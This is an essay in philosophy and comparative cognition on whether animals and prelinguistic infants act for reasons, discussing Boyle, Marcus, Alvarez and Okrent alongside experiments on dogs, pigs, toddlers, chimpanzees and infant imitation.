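Someone running from a bull doesn't stop to ask whether the bull is a sufficient reason for running. McDowell requires only that the runner *could* ask. But it is not obvious why an unused ability should make any difference to the running.

Matthew Boyle answers that reason transforms an animal's nature rather than merely adding to it. On an *additive* account, people have much the same perceptions and desires as dogs, plus an ability to inspect these and sometimes overrule them. A person and a dog would then run from the bull in the same way, with the person's extra ability unused. On a *transformative* account, a rational creature perceives and wants things differently from the start. A rough comparison is learning to read. Someone who can read can't help seeing the word on a stop sign, and doesn't have to work it out from the shapes. Similarly,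 a person sees the bull as something that makes it sensible to run, whether or not they have time to think about it.

In "Additive Theories of Rationality" (2016), Boyle argues that the additive account divides the person. If Jess's hunger is just like a dog's, it seems to act on her reasoning from outside, and it is hard to see how the two belong to one mind. Boyle compares this problem with Descartes's difficulty in explaining how an immaterial mind could move a body.

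This comparison is helpful but not decisive, since hunger often does feel like a hand on one's back. A defender of the additive account could also say that hunger and reasoning belong to one mind because each affects the other, and that Descartes was in trouble only because he thought mind and body were different substances. Boyle's own account also faces a difficulty. If reason transforms our other mental capacities, words like "want", "know" and "intend" may mean one thing applied to people and another applied to cats. Marcus accepts the idea of transformation and tries to explain how a cat and a person can both act intentionally without the word "intentionally" being merely ambiguous.

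### Anscombe's cat

Wittgenstein gave a cat stalking a bird as an example of the natural expression of an intention. Anscombe objected to the phrase, and *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* (Richter, 2020) examines the dispute. Anscombe describes the cat slinking along with its eye fixed on the bird and its whiskers twitching. She says we explain these movements by what the cat is doing in making them, which is stalking the bird. We also consider that the cat sees the bird, and what it does with the bird if it catches it. She thought this was enough for the cat to have an intention, but not to express one.

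Anscombe held that people have *practical knowledge* of their intentional actions, meaning that they can say what they are doing without watching themselves do it. Marcus argues that the cat has practical knowledge too, although it can't put it into words. He relies on Hyman's view that acting on a fact requires knowing it. The cat slinks instead of scrambling, and keeps out of the bird's line of sight, because it is stalking. It is therefore acting on the fact that it is stalking, so on Hyman's view it must know that fact. The heart's right ventricle pumps blood into the pulmonary artery in order to get it to the lungs, but not because it knows anything.

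Marcus may overestimate what the cat knows about its own action. To explain the slinking, we may need to say only that the cat wants the bird and sees where it is. It may then be acting on facts about the bird and not on any fact about itself. But if the cat knows less about what it is doing than Marcus supposes, it is even less like a person, so this objection doesn't help those who think that animals have reasons.

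According to Marcus, the cat can't have a *pure intention*, one that doesn't show in anything it does. He gets this idea from Martin Gustafsson's reading of Anscombe. A person can decide on Monday to catch a mouse on Friday and not think about the mouse again until then. The cat's intention exists only in what the cat is doing, though Marcus interprets "doing" broadly. A cat waiting by a mousehole is doing something about the mouse, and so is a cat struggling against someone holding it back. He thinks a human intention is a judgement that something is to be done, and like other judgements, it can last while the person is thinking about something else.

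This difference affects how people and cats can fail. Stephen Finlay holds that nobody can intend an end without intending whatever they believe to be the necessary means. Korsgaard says that people can, but only when they are irrational, for instance because of rage or grief. Marcus, who sides with Korsgaard, describes a graduate student called Alan, who has spent ten years on his dissertation. The department he most wants to join has offered him a job, provided that he submits by morning. At 3 a.m., in despair over the last changes, he pours a pot of coffee over the laptop that holds the only copy. Alan still seems to want the job and to remember that he needs the dissertation to get it, but he has lost sight of that aim.

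A cat may spill coffee on a laptop, but it can't thwart its own aims as Alan does. If it believes it must slink to catch a bird and doesn't slink, then on Marcus's view it is no longer trying to catch the bird. It can waver between two aims, but it can't keep an aim while acting against it.

So cats and people both usually take the means to their ends, but Marcus explains this differently in the two cases. People do it because they understand that they can't reach an end without the means. Suppose you are going to St Louis, the airport and the roads are closed, and there is only one train left. If a friend advises you to go but not to take the train, you reject the advice because it makes no sense. The cat has no such understanding and doesn't need it, because its aim and its behaviour can't diverge.

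Marcus acknowledges that he has not argued that animals fail to grasp the connection between ends and means, and he says that his claim that language gives us the capacity to grasp such things needs "a robust defense". He also allows that some animals may have the human kind of agency. His main aim is to describe two kinds of agency, so he could keep his account if an ape turned out to have pure intentions, but he would have to give up the idea that language is necessary for them.

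### What Alvarez asks for

Alvarez objects more directly to Glock's claim that animals act for reasons. In "Intelligence and Reasons in Animals" (2022), an essay in *Wittgenstein and Beyond*, Alvarez argues that we can explain the behaviour Glock describes without supposing that animals are aware *that* anything is so. Alvarez also argues that Glock underestimates how complex an animal's abilities would have to be for his explanation to be right.

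Seeing a shut gate may not be the same as being aware that the gate is shut. A dog could see the gate as something it can't get through, much as it sees a low wall as something it can jump. The psychologist J. J. Gibson called such opportunities for action *affordances*. If affordances can be reasons, a possibility that *Can Affordances Be Reasons* (2023) considers, they might support the view that animals act for reasons. But even if the dog's reason is something in its surroundings, the dog needs some kind of awareness of it, and seeing what it can jump over may be a less demanding kind than knowing a fact.

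For Alvarez, an animal that responds to reasons reflectively must not only be aware of the fact but also be capable of "some sort of normative or axiological thinking", that is, thinking about what it ought to do or what is good. Niederl and Virányi divide this challenge into the questions of whether animals can grasp that a fact favours an action and when their behaviour entitles us to say that they do. The second question is hard because a dog will go round to the back whether it takes the shut gate to favour a detour or merely responds to the gate being shut.

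Talking is also behaviour, so if no behaviour could distinguish these dogs, we would be in a similar position with people. We credit Jess with a thought about reasons partly because she says that being hungry is no reason to eat before an operation, and then doesn't eat. Alvarez's challenge is therefore best read as a demand for better evidence. Glock's examples show animals choosing flexibly, but an animal can respond flexibly to facts without thinking about what those facts favour.

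### Being drawn to what a fact favours

Requiring thoughts about reasons seems too strict for people as well, as Butterfill's example of people running for a bus suggests. Niederl and Virányi adopt a milder requirement, that the agent be competently attracted to what the facts favour, which comes from the *competence accounts* of Kurt Sylvan and Errol Lord.

A goalkeeper who sees the striker's hips turn and dives to the left has no time to think that the turn is a reason to dive left. But the goalkeeper feels pulled to the left because of a skill in telling which way to dive, and a good goalkeeper would feel less of a pull if the striker were known for bluffing with the hips. If taking something as a reason requires no more than this, animals may be able to do it.

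The requirement may now exclude nothing, not even the leopard frog, which is drawn to dark specks. In a pond this works well enough. To exclude the frog, we should say that a competent creature follows what a fact *favours*, so that its attraction to an action changes when the same fact stops favouring that action. The rats that press less for sugar after tasting it again meet this condition in a way, because the lever still gives sugar but sugar is no longer worth pressing for. Alvarez could reply that only the rats' wants have changed, and that they have made no judgement about reasons.

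A harder case would keep both the wants and the original fact the same. A dog standing at the shut gate usually has good reason to go round to the back. If its owner is walking up with the key, the gate is still shut and the dog still wants to get in, but the shut gate no longer favours the long way round. If the dog waited the first time this happened, without having already learned that owners with keys open gates for it, it would be responding to a change in what the fact favours. Some experimenters have tried to create such situations.

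Melis and Monsó draw a similar distinction for belief. Their gazelle at the waterhole treats the rustle as a reason to change its view, without representing it as one. They think many animals do this, since it requires sensitivity to evidence but no scrutiny of it. Niederl goes further in the case of action and claims that, by Glock's own criteria for having a concept, animals can conceptualise reasons as reasons. Glock disagrees because he thinks the concept of a reason requires language.

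Korsgaard would probably say these accounts leave out what matters. A competent dog does what its reasons favour, but it never asks whether they are good reasons. As Butterfill puts it, the apparent concern with rationality in such actions is "entirely nature's doing".

The goalkeeper doesn't seem to be thinking about that during the dive either. We could say that the goalkeeper still dives for a reason because they could reflect on it afterwards, but then we need something like Boyle's argument to show that this ability makes the dive itself different. If we consider only the dive and the skill behind it, a dog catching a ball may be doing the same kind of thing. Whether animals can act for reasons on the competence account therefore depends largely on whether we accept the transformative account of human nature.

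### Goals before principles

Okrent's *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons* asks what reflective agents must already be able to do. Okrent contrasts Aristotle's followers, who hold that acting for a reason requires acting to achieve goals, with Kant's, who hold that it requires being able to act because one acknowledges a principle. Okrent argues that a creature can have goals without having principles, but must have goals in order to have principles.

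A lion hunting a buffalo illustrates the Aristotelian view. If the lion perceives that the buffalo is upwind, she crouches in the long grass. If she perceives that it is downwind and hasn't noticed her, she may circle round it. We can't explain her movements by the buffalo's position alone, because she might be asleep, not hungry, or mistaken about where it is, so we have to mention what she wants and how she takes things to be. On Okrent's definition, an agent has a reason of its own to do something if doing it would help achieve one of its goals in the world as the agent perceives it. The lion therefore has a reason to crouch, even if she isn't aware that she has it.

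Okrent doesn't extend this to everything with a goal. Plants and wasps act to achieve ends, but they don't have reasons, because they can't adapt flexibly to new conditions or respond to their mistakes as mistakes by correcting them. Responding to mistakes "as mistakes" comes close to what Alvarez doubts animals can do. But Okrent seems to mean only that the lion changes course when the hunt is going wrong, which lions do.

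The argument against the Kantian tradition begins with Wittgenstein's point that a rule does not settle how it should be applied. If people could act for a reason only by acknowledging a rule, then to apply that rule in one way rather than another for a reason, they would need to acknowledge a second rule about applying the first, then a third about applying the second, and so on without end. So people must be able to act for some reasons without acknowledging any rule. This regress concerns how to apply rules, whereas Glock's concerned how anyone could learn to reflect.

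Brandom can answer with his example of a group that enforced its customs by beatings before anyone could state a rule. Okrent argues that if punishment is simply any response that makes behaviour less frequent, then whatever people do after their training is a result of it and conforms to how the community trained them, so nobody could break a rule. To allow for rule-breaking, we have to say that punishing someone means trying to give them something they want to avoid. The attempt can fail, perhaps because the punisher is wrong about what the other person dislikes, as when a parent sends a child to its room and the child is happy there. Both the people who give the beatings and the people who receive them must therefore have wants and goals before they have any norms.

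This is a strong objection to the view that creatures without language have no wants or beliefs. Okrent adds that Brandom's definition of actions as performances for which it is appropriate to offer reasons can't rescue this view, because offering a reason can be appropriate even if nobody is able to do it. When Okrent's dog drops a toy at his feet and nuzzles him, the appropriate explanation is that the dog wants to play fetch. That explanation would still be appropriate if there were no one to give it, just as a pleasant thing would still be pleasant if no creature were there to enjoy it.

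The dependence claim is much less of a problem for Korsgaard, who already thinks that animals have goals and perceive what would serve them. She can agree that reflection developed from that kind of life and still say that reflection changed it. Boyle can also agree that our ancestors had goals before they had principles, while denying that a reflective adult's goals are the same kind of thing. Okrent shows that reflective agents must be animals with goals. Whether those goals give an animal *reasons* depends on what a reason is, and Korsgaard need not accept Okrent's definition.

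### Words and behaviour

Some of this disagreement is about the word "reason". An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defined a motivating reason as one that the agent takes to favour and justify the action, and that guides the agent in acting. The current version mentions only that the reason guides the agent. A cat that can't take anything to favour an action has no motivating reasons under the older definition, but it may have many under the current one.

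The word "reason" has other meanings too. Korsgaard, in *The Activity of Reason*, notes that people use it for a general capacity of the mind, and also for following, or merely conforming to, principles such as the rules of logic. A rat that stops working for sugar it dislikes conforms to a sensible principle, but on her view it lacks the capacity. Keil has collected the qualifications that philosophers add when they attribute mental abilities to animals, such as "only in an attenuated sense" and "not in a full-blown sense". If one philosopher says that dogs have reasons, though not in the full-blown sense, and another says that dogs have no reasons in the full sense, they may agree about what dogs can do.

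Boyle claims that a person's hunger differs in kind from a dog's, even when both simply eat. This claim about human nature is more than verbal, but it yields no clear prediction about animals. One can support it by arguing about what makes a mind a unity, but watching a person and a dog eat won't settle it.

Marcus's account is easier to test, because he says what a cat can't do. Animals that prepare for the future are a promising place to look. In a 2007 experiment by Raby and colleagues, western scrub-jays learned that they got breakfast in one compartment but not in another. When the experimenters unexpectedly gave them nuts to store one evening, the jays put more of them in the compartment without breakfast. Storing the nuts already carries out an aim, so this isn't a pure intention. But if the aim lasts through the night while the jay does nothing about it, it starts to look like one.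 Marcus could answer that hunger and a memory of where the nuts are is enough to explain why the jay goes to them in the morning. To challenge him, researchers would need an animal that resumes an interrupted plan when its present wants and surroundings don't explain why.

McDowell's and Korsgaard's claims about stepping back also have consequences for behaviour, although these are harder to isolate. A dog that has learned to leave a steak alone may sit and look at it for some time. It may be holding back only because it wants to avoid a scolding, in which case one inclination has outweighed another. Jess holds back because she thinks that her hunger is not a good enough reason to eat. To find out whether a dog can do anything similar, we would have to give it grounds to doubt what its inclination rests on, without changing anything it wants or fears.

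## Whether animals and toddlers respond to doubts about their evidence

Suppose Amy tells you that it is raining, and you believe her. Then you look out of the window and see a dry street and a blue sky. This is *overriding evidence*, which is evidence that a belief is false. Now suppose instead that you can't see out, but you learn that Amy hasn't been outside all day and likes to make up weather reports. This is *undermining evidence*, which is evidence that the grounds for a belief are unreliable. It may well be raining, but you no longer have a reason to think so.

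A dog that responded to undermining evidence would be treating something that moves it to act as a poor reason to do so. That would come close to what Korsgaard and McDowell think only people can do. Melis and Monsó propose looking for this ability in animals, and think some existing experiments already hint at it.

### Doubting a source without words

On Korsgaard's account, a reflective creature identifies its evidence as evidence and assesses it. People usually show that they can do both by answering questions. In an example from Melis and Monsó, Bill thinks a rail strike will be called off. When someone asks him why, he says he heard on the radio that the workers' demands had been accepted. Bill knows that this news is relevant to the strike and that the weather forecast isn't, and he sees how strongly the news supports his belief. But his answer also expresses a thought about one of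 his own thoughts, and many philosophers and psychologists believe such thoughts require language.

Undermining evidence avoids this problem. If you learn that Amy is unreliable, you should be wary of her next report about the weather. That requires you to identify the report as evidence about the weather and to judge that it may mislead you. Those are the two parts of reflection, but the report is an event in the world, just as the rain is, so doubting it need not involve thinking about your own thoughts. The gazelle at the waterhole does something simpler, because the rustle in the bushes bears directly on whether a predator is near. Amy's unreliability bears only on how far to trust her report, not on whether it is raining.

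If this is right, it provides the evidence Alvarez asked for that an animal is sensitive to what facts favour as well as to the facts themselves. Niederl and Virányi accept this part of the argument, agreeing that nobody can respond to a change in how strongly a fact supports something without keeping track of that support.

Melis and Monsó say that responding to undermining evidence would be enough to show reflection, but they allow that there may be other ways to show it. An animal that failed every such test could still act for reasons in Hurley's or Glock's sense, since neither requires an animal to assess its reasons. The tests also primarily concern belief, although experimenters have to infer what an animal believes from where it looks for food.

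### Informants who mislead

An animal may stop following a bad informant without thinking anything about the informant. Each time it follows the informant's directions and finds nothing, it may only learn that there is no food in that place, and after enough disappointments it loses interest. Melis and Monsó therefore set a stricter standard. The animal should refuse to follow the unreliable informant the first time they meet in a new situation, while still following a reliable informant in the same situation.

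"Acting for Reasons Without Language" finds no experiment that fully meets this standard, but a study of vervet monkeys by Cheney and Seyfarth (1988) comes near it. Vervets give a "wrr" call when another group of monkeys appears. Cheney and Seyfarth hid loudspeakers and repeatedly played one monkey's wrr when no other group was around. Her companions soon paid little attention to her wrrs but still responded to everyone else's. They then also largely dismissed her "chutter", a different call that signals a fight with another group. The new call changed the situation only slightly, since both calls are about other groups and came in the same voice. The monkeys also paid less attention to her calls rather than ignoring them completely.

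Takaoka and colleagues (2015) tested dogs with a person who pointed to one of two containers. At first the person always pointed to the one with food in it, and the dogs followed the pointing. Then the person sometimes pointed to the empty one, and the dogs still tended to follow. In a third phase the person was reliable again, but the dogs tended not to follow. To check that the dogs weren't just tired of the game, the experimenters repeated it with other dogs and a new person in the third phase, and these dogs followed the new person's pointing. Melis and Monsó suggest that the dogs may have been guided by the thought that the first person was unreliable and the new one was not.

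Niederl and Virányi have a simpler explanation. The dogs had learned to expect food where this person pointed, and then the food repeatedly failed to appear. Animals usually come to respond less to a signal once food stops following it. The dogs had no such history with the newcomer, and dogs generally follow pointing. This explanation doesn't involve the dogs judging anyone's reliability.

They call the general difficulty the *Acquisition Problem*. Animals in these studies learn that a source is unreliable by being let down by it many times, and each letdown is overriding evidence. If the test uses the same person, gesture and reward, it will also bring back any bad feeling the animal has attached to them. The test therefore can't distinguish an animal that doubts its informant from one that has come to dislike its informant. People usually learn about unreliable sources this way too. You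 probably came to distrust Amy by getting wet. But you can show in many other ways that you have drawn a conclusion about Amy, such as by telling a friend not to listen to her.

Niederl and Virányi don't conclude that the dogs lack reflection. Under Morgan's canon, we would prefer the simpler explanation, but they rely on the principle that we shouldn't prefer either explanation until some evidence favours it.

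Their objection is weaker against an experiment with chimpanzees and grapes. Krachun and colleagues (2016) put a large grape behind a lens that made it look small and a small grape behind a lens that made it look large. The chimpanzees had seen which grape went where. All of them came to choose the grape that looked smaller, and Melis and Monsó take this as a sign that the chimpanzees understood that a grape can merely *seem* big. Niederl and Virányi reply that after a few disappointments the chimpanzees had learned to avoid the big-looking grape when it was in a box. But chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn to pass over what looks like more in order to get more, and Sheba kept failing at it with sweets. If the chimpanzees learned this rule quickly, something about the lenses must have helped them. They may have understood what a lens does, or it may have been enough to see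 the big-looking grape itself turn out to be small, whereas Sheba saw a big pile of sweets go to someone else.

### New clues from the same people

Giacomo Melis and Zsófia Virányi then helped design an experiment in which the clues themselves changed. *Nonverbal Rationality?* (Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 36 two-year-olds in Scotland and 39 pet dogs and 21 pigs in Austria. The children were too young to give reasons for their beliefs but old enough to walk round a screen and look behind it.

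Each subject faced two screens, one of which hid a reward (a small toy for the children, sausage or cheese for the dogs, and apple or bread for the pigs). Before the subject chose a side, a human informant gave a clue. One informant's clues were always right, and another's were right only half the time. A third informant, also always right, introduced each new kind of clue. The informants wore white, black or striped clothes so that subjects could tell them apart.

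In the first 18 trials, the informants crouched behind one of the screens. In the next 16, they knelt between the screens and lifted a container above one of them. In the last ten, a sound came from behind one screen. The three clues had nothing in common, so a subject that had only learned not to trust crouching would have no reason to be suspicious when an informant lifted a container. A subject that had concluded that a particular person was unreliable should have been wary of that person, and only that person, in the first trials with each new clue.

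None of the three groups behaved like this. They followed the reliable and unreliable informants equally often and took about as long to choose with either. In four further tasks, they chose between the two people, who stood in front of the screens, pointed at bowls, held out rewards or waited beside a container that wouldn't open. Subjects chose the reliable informant 49.78% of the time. Of the 88 subjects that completed these tasks, four chose the reliable informant more than 80% of the time, and another four chose the unreliable one that often.

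But they became less willing to follow anyone as the clues changed, and this was already visible in the first trial with each new clue. The decline was steepest in the children and smaller in the dogs, and in the pigs it fell just short of statistical significance. The dogs were by far the most trusting, following about 91% of clues on average, compared with about 58% for the pigs. Even when the clues were sounds, the dogs followed more than three-quarters of the time.

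Blakey and colleagues consider two explanations. The subjects may have treated the informants as a single source and concluded that it was unreliable, which would still be a response to undermining evidence. Or they may just have become less sure what to do in a long and confusing experiment. The second explanation seems better. The informants, including the person who introduced the clues, were right in 36 of the 44 trials, so a subject that treated them as one source would have done best to keep following them. The dogs mostly did, but the children and pigs ended up following no more often than chance, which would be a poor response to a source that was usually right.

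However, the experiment is not strong evidence that toddlers and animals *can't* doubt a source. It included only eight misleading trials, and two of them came too late to affect how subjects responded to a new clue. It is also harder to recognize that an informant is unreliable when they are right half the time than when they are always wrong. The researchers excluded 54 of the 150 subjects, mostly because they didn't follow the clues in the first place. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* reports that how much even adults distinguish between informants depends on how strong the counterevidence is. Four- and five-year-olds, who can already talk, do revise a belief when they learn that their reason for it was a bad one.

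Compared with Takaoka's study, the result lends some support to Niederl and Virányi. Takaoka's dogs told a bad informant from a new one when both pointed, but other dogs showed no sign of telling a bad informant from a good one when the clues kept changing. We would expect this if Takaoka's dogs had stopped trusting one person's pointing without forming an opinion of the person. However, the two experiments differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the matter.

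Success might not have settled the question either. Following the reliable informant brings more food, so a subject might come to prefer that person, whatever the clue, without judging anyone's reliability. Blakey and colleagues accept that if reflective responses develop from unreflective ones, some unreflective explanation will probably always be available in principle.

### The apple that was a stone

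Chimpanzees have done much better. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025, *Science*) compared chimpanzees' responses to conflicting evidence with the predictions of a formal model of rational belief revision. As the model predicts, the chimpanzees kept to their first choice when the evidence for the alternative was weaker and switched when it was stronger. They live at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, and 15 to 23 of them took part in each of the five experiments, according to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*.

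A calculation with invented numbers shows why a rational chooser would behave this way. Suppose an apple is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. The chooser sees what looks like an apple in the left box, which makes the left nine times as likely as the right. Then a rattle comes from the right box, which by itself would make the right three times as likely as the left. Together the clues give odds of nine to three, or three to one, in favour of the left, so the chooser would stay with the left box, though less confidently than before. If the rattle came first, the chooser would start with the right box and switch after seeing the apple, because the combined odds are the same in either order.

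In the first two experiments, the chimpanzees got a clue about one of two boxes, chose a box, got a clue about the other and chose again. A strong clue was seeing a person put a piece of apple in the box, or seeing the apple through a clear side. A weak clue was a rattle or a few crumbs, ScienceAlert reports. The chimpanzees switched boxes far more often when the weak clue came first. Fifteen chimpanzees took part in each experiment, according to *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, a summary of a talk on this research.

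A chimpanzee could choose a box where it saw food over one where it heard a rattle without thinking about evidence, if the sight of food attracts it more than the rattle does. In the third experiment, one box had a strong clue, one had a weak clue and one had none. The experimenters removed the box with the strong clue before the chimpanzees could choose, and the chimpanzees mostly picked the one with the weak clue. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Live Science that they must therefore have considered both clues (*Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*). They must at least have remembered the weak one. But they would make the same choice if the stronger clue just made its box more attractive, because the box with the weak clue would then be the most attractive one left.

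The fourth experiment is harder to explain in that way. The chimpanzees got a strong clue about one box and a weak clue about the other, then a further weak clue about the second box. Sometimes the experimenter just rattled that box again, and sometimes the chimpanzees heard a second piece of food drop into it. They were more likely to change their minds when they heard the food drop. This is sensible, since a second rattle adds almost no information to the first. A sceptic could answer that animals tend to take less notice of any sound the second time they hear it, or that two pieces of apple are more attractive than one.

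The fifth experiment introduced undermining evidence. A chimpanzee heard something rattle in a box and chose that box. The experimenter then took out a stone, which could have made the noise. In a visual version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it. In both versions, the chimpanzee learned that its clue was worthless, but not that the box had no food in it.

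As a control for each version, the experimenter sometimes revealed a leaf, which doesn't rattle, instead of the stone, or a fully transparent screen instead of the picture. The 22 chimpanzees in this experiment were significantly more likely to switch boxes after seeing the stone or the picture than after seeing the leaf or the clear screen, and the effect was about the same size for sounds and sights. Engelmann told 404 Media that nobody had really believed the chimpanzees would do it.

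Cathal O'Madagain, a cognitive scientist who was not involved in this experiment, thinks it shows a kind of rationality that the first two don't, because the chimpanzees had to keep track of the original clue and connect it with the new one. In an earlier study that came close to this, *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* (2022), he and his colleagues let apes choose between two boxes after looking through a window in each. They then turned the boxes to reveal a second window, sometimes with a lens that made the contents look bigger or smaller, so that the new view contradicted the old one. The apes could look in from above before making a final choice, and were more likely to do so when the two views conflicted. They looked first in the box they had originally thought was better. Children aged three to five also double-checked, though disagreement with another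 child affected them more than a conflicting view did. Melis and Monsó see this as a step towards reflection but not reflection itself, since an animal can be torn between two clues without thinking about either of them *as* a clue.

### Whether the objection reaches the chimpanzees

Niederl and Virányi make essentially the same complaint about the chimpanzee study in a footnote, but on a different ground. They say the new evidence overrides the chimpanzees' earlier evidence rather than undermining it, because it makes the earlier evidence irrelevant and doesn't merely cast doubt on it.

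As it stands, this is puzzling. They define undermining evidence as whatever alters the worth of other evidence, and reducing a clue's worth to nothing surely alters it. If you discover that Amy's report was a line from a play, the report becomes irrelevant to the weather, but you have still learned nothing about whether it is raining.

The Acquisition Problem doesn't obviously apply either. The dogs learned about their informant through a series of failures, whereas a chimpanzee that sees the stone learns at once why the rattle is poor evidence. The problem would apply if the chimpanzees went through many such trials and gradually learned that boxes with stones are poor choices. The clearest evidence would therefore be what each chimpanzee did the first time it saw the stone.

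A better way to develop the footnote is to suppose that the chimpanzee, on hearing the rattle, forms a belief about the rattling thing, namely that it is an apple. Seeing that the thing is a stone then *overrides* this belief, just as seeing a dry street overrides the belief that it is raining. The chimpanzee expected food in the box only because it took the rattling thing to be food, so it loses interest in the box. It never has to think that the rattle was poor evidence. The same goes for the picture, since the thing that looked like an apple turns out to be a piece of paper.

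The controls rule out some cruder explanations, but not this one. If finding rubbish in the box had simply put the chimpanzees off, the leaf should have put them off too. (Chimpanzees eat leaves, so a leaf may disappoint them less than a stone, but this wouldn't explain the trials with the picture.) To treat the stone and the leaf differently, a chimpanzee has to connect the stone with the noise it heard earlier. That is an impressive inference about causes, whether or not it is also an assessment of evidence.

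A further experiment, in which the chimpanzee gets no clue about the second box, could help to separate the two explanations. A chimpanzee that merely discounts the rattle would have no reason to prefer either box and should switch about half the time, whereas one that concludes "stone here, so no apple here" should switch almost every time.

Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees explicitly represent and weigh evidence in a reflective process. Christopher Krupenye, who studies animal cognition and did not take part in the study, also thinks that they reflect in some way, but he doesn't claim to know what that reflection consists of. He says in the Scientific American article *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that the chimpanzees may think mainly in pictures. That is compatible with the explanation that they change their minds about what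 is rattling, because a chimpanzee could picture an apple in the box and then picture a stone there instead. It would find it hard to picture the rattle being a bad reason to expect an apple.

The summary of the talk also describes an experiment in which a competitor chose the opposite box. The 22 chimpanzees could tell whether the competitor had seen any evidence, even when they couldn't see the evidence themselves. They changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did, although the difference was only just significant. The chimpanzees seem to be sensitive to whether another animal's choice is based on evidence. This is a promising direction, because the value of the competitor's choice as a clue depends on something other than the choice itself.

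### A tunnel worth choosing only when someone is watching

Niederl and Virányi suggest two ways around the Acquisition Problem. The first is to let an animal learn that a source is unreliable by watching others. You can come to distrust Amy without getting wet if you notice that her friends ignore her weather reports. Similarly, an animal could watch how others respond to an informant it has never met. If it then declined to follow that informant, its own disappointments couldn't be the reason. But it might only have picked up the others' dislike of the informant, without forming any view about whether the informant's pointing was a good guide to food.

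Their second suggestion drops the reference to belief, and they think it is more promising. An animal can get food through either of two tunnels, which are alike except that one is transparent and the other opaque. When nobody is around, the animal should have no preference. When a competitor is watching, the opaque tunnel hides the animal from view, so the tunnel's opacity becomes a reason to choose it. The competitor's presence changes what another fact favours, much as the owner walking up with a key changes what the shut gate favours.

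The animal learns in three separate training phases that there is food at the end of the tunnels, that one tunnel is opaque, and that the experimenter competes for food. It first encounters all three facts together in the test. If it chooses the opaque tunnel on that first occasion, and only when the competitor is watching, learning about the combination in training cannot explain its choice.

Ariane Veit and Niederl have developed this design into a study of dogs, but it was still an unpublished manuscript in early 2026 and its results are not yet public. Several published experiments are similar. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) conceal visual and auditory information from others*, by Alicia Melis (not the Melis who wrote with Monsó), Call and Tomasello (2006), describes chimpanzees competing with a person who could pull food out of their reach. The chimpanzees preferred to reach through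 an opaque tunnel rather than a clear one and, when the person was looking away, through a silent tunnel rather than a noisy one. In a study by Karg and colleagues (2015), two containers had lids that looked identical, but the chimpanzees had previously found that they could see through one and not the other. They preferred to steal from the container with the opaque lid.

In *Canine perspective taking*, by Huber, van der Wolf and colleagues (2025), dogs first explored a room with two plates of food, only one of which was in a person's line of sight. During the test, the person was absent, but loudspeakers played the sound of the person cutting carrots. The dogs tended to steal from the plate that the person couldn't have seen. According to PetBook, 73 dogs took part, and a control group heard street noise instead.

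An experiment described on a Scientific American blog is even closer to what Niederl and Virányi have in mind. Dogs could take food from a noisy container or a silent one while a person sat between the containers. They preferred the silent container when the person's head was down, but showed little preference when the person was looking at them and would have caught them anyway. So silence mattered to the dogs mainly when it would help them, which is the pattern the tunnel test is designed to detect.

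Pet dogs, however, have had years to learn that they can steal food unpunished if they do it quietly while people are looking elsewhere. Three training phases in a laboratory can't remove what a dog has learned at home, and the tunnel test will have the same problem. Pigs from a research herd might be better subjects, since they have had fewer chances to steal food from people.

A sceptic could also say that an animal might pass by working out where the competitor can't see it and going there. The animal would then be thinking about tunnels and competitors rather than reasons. Niederl and Virányi can answer that they require only competent attraction to what a fact favours, and that an animal that passed would have shown it. Korsgaard would still want to know whether the animal, once hidden in the tunnel, could ask itself whether being unseen was a good enough reason to take the food.

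## Infants who act before they can speak

A dog can't say whether it thought being unseen was a good enough reason to steal food. A one-year-old can't say such things either, but she will be able to in a few years, which makes infants a separate test. Someone who denies that dogs act for reasons only has to say what dogs lack, but with children they must also explain how acting for reasons begins, since infants reach for things and crawl after them long before they talk.

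Many of the relevant abilities seem to appear between the ages of one and four, when children are also learning to talk. If a three-year-old passes a test, it is hard to know how much language helped her. Results from the first year and a half of life would be the most useful evidence, but psychologists dispute those results most.

### Lighting a lamp with the forehead

In 1988 the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult switching on a lamp by pressing it with the forehead. A week later, two-thirds of the infants used their foreheads too, while none of the infants who hadn't seen this did. György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király wondered why infants would copy such an awkward action when they could have used their hands. In 2002 they repeated the demonstration for two groups, one watching an adult whose hands were free and the other an adult who pretended to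 be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. Of the infants who saw free hands, 69% later used their heads, compared with 21% of those who saw the blanket.

Gergely and his colleagues concluded that infants judge whether an action is a sensible means to its goal. On their account, infants assume that an adult who uses her head instead of her free hands must have some reason to, so it may be worth trying. If she is clutching a blanket, she has no choice, and an infant with free hands needn't copy her. If this is right, 14-month-olds can tell that a fact about someone's situation makes an action sensible for her but not for them.

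Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket had merely distracted the infants. They repeated both conditions with 14 infants in each and got similar results. Ten infants used their heads after seeing free hands, and four did after seeing the blanket. Another 15 infants first played for five minutes with the adult while she was wrapped in the blanket and had to kick the ball. Her hands were just as occupied when she lit the lamp, but 11 of these infants used their heads. A fourth group, also of 15, saw free hands and two red smiley faces on the table. Eight used their heads, which did not differ significantly from either of the original conditions.

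Moritz Daum, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* (2012) that these results rule out rational thinking as the explanation. A defender of that explanation could still reply that the infants had watched this woman manage without her hands for five minutes, so perhaps they took her use of her head to be a choice. But if infants are being rational both when they copy her and when they don't, it is hard to see what result could count against the explanation.

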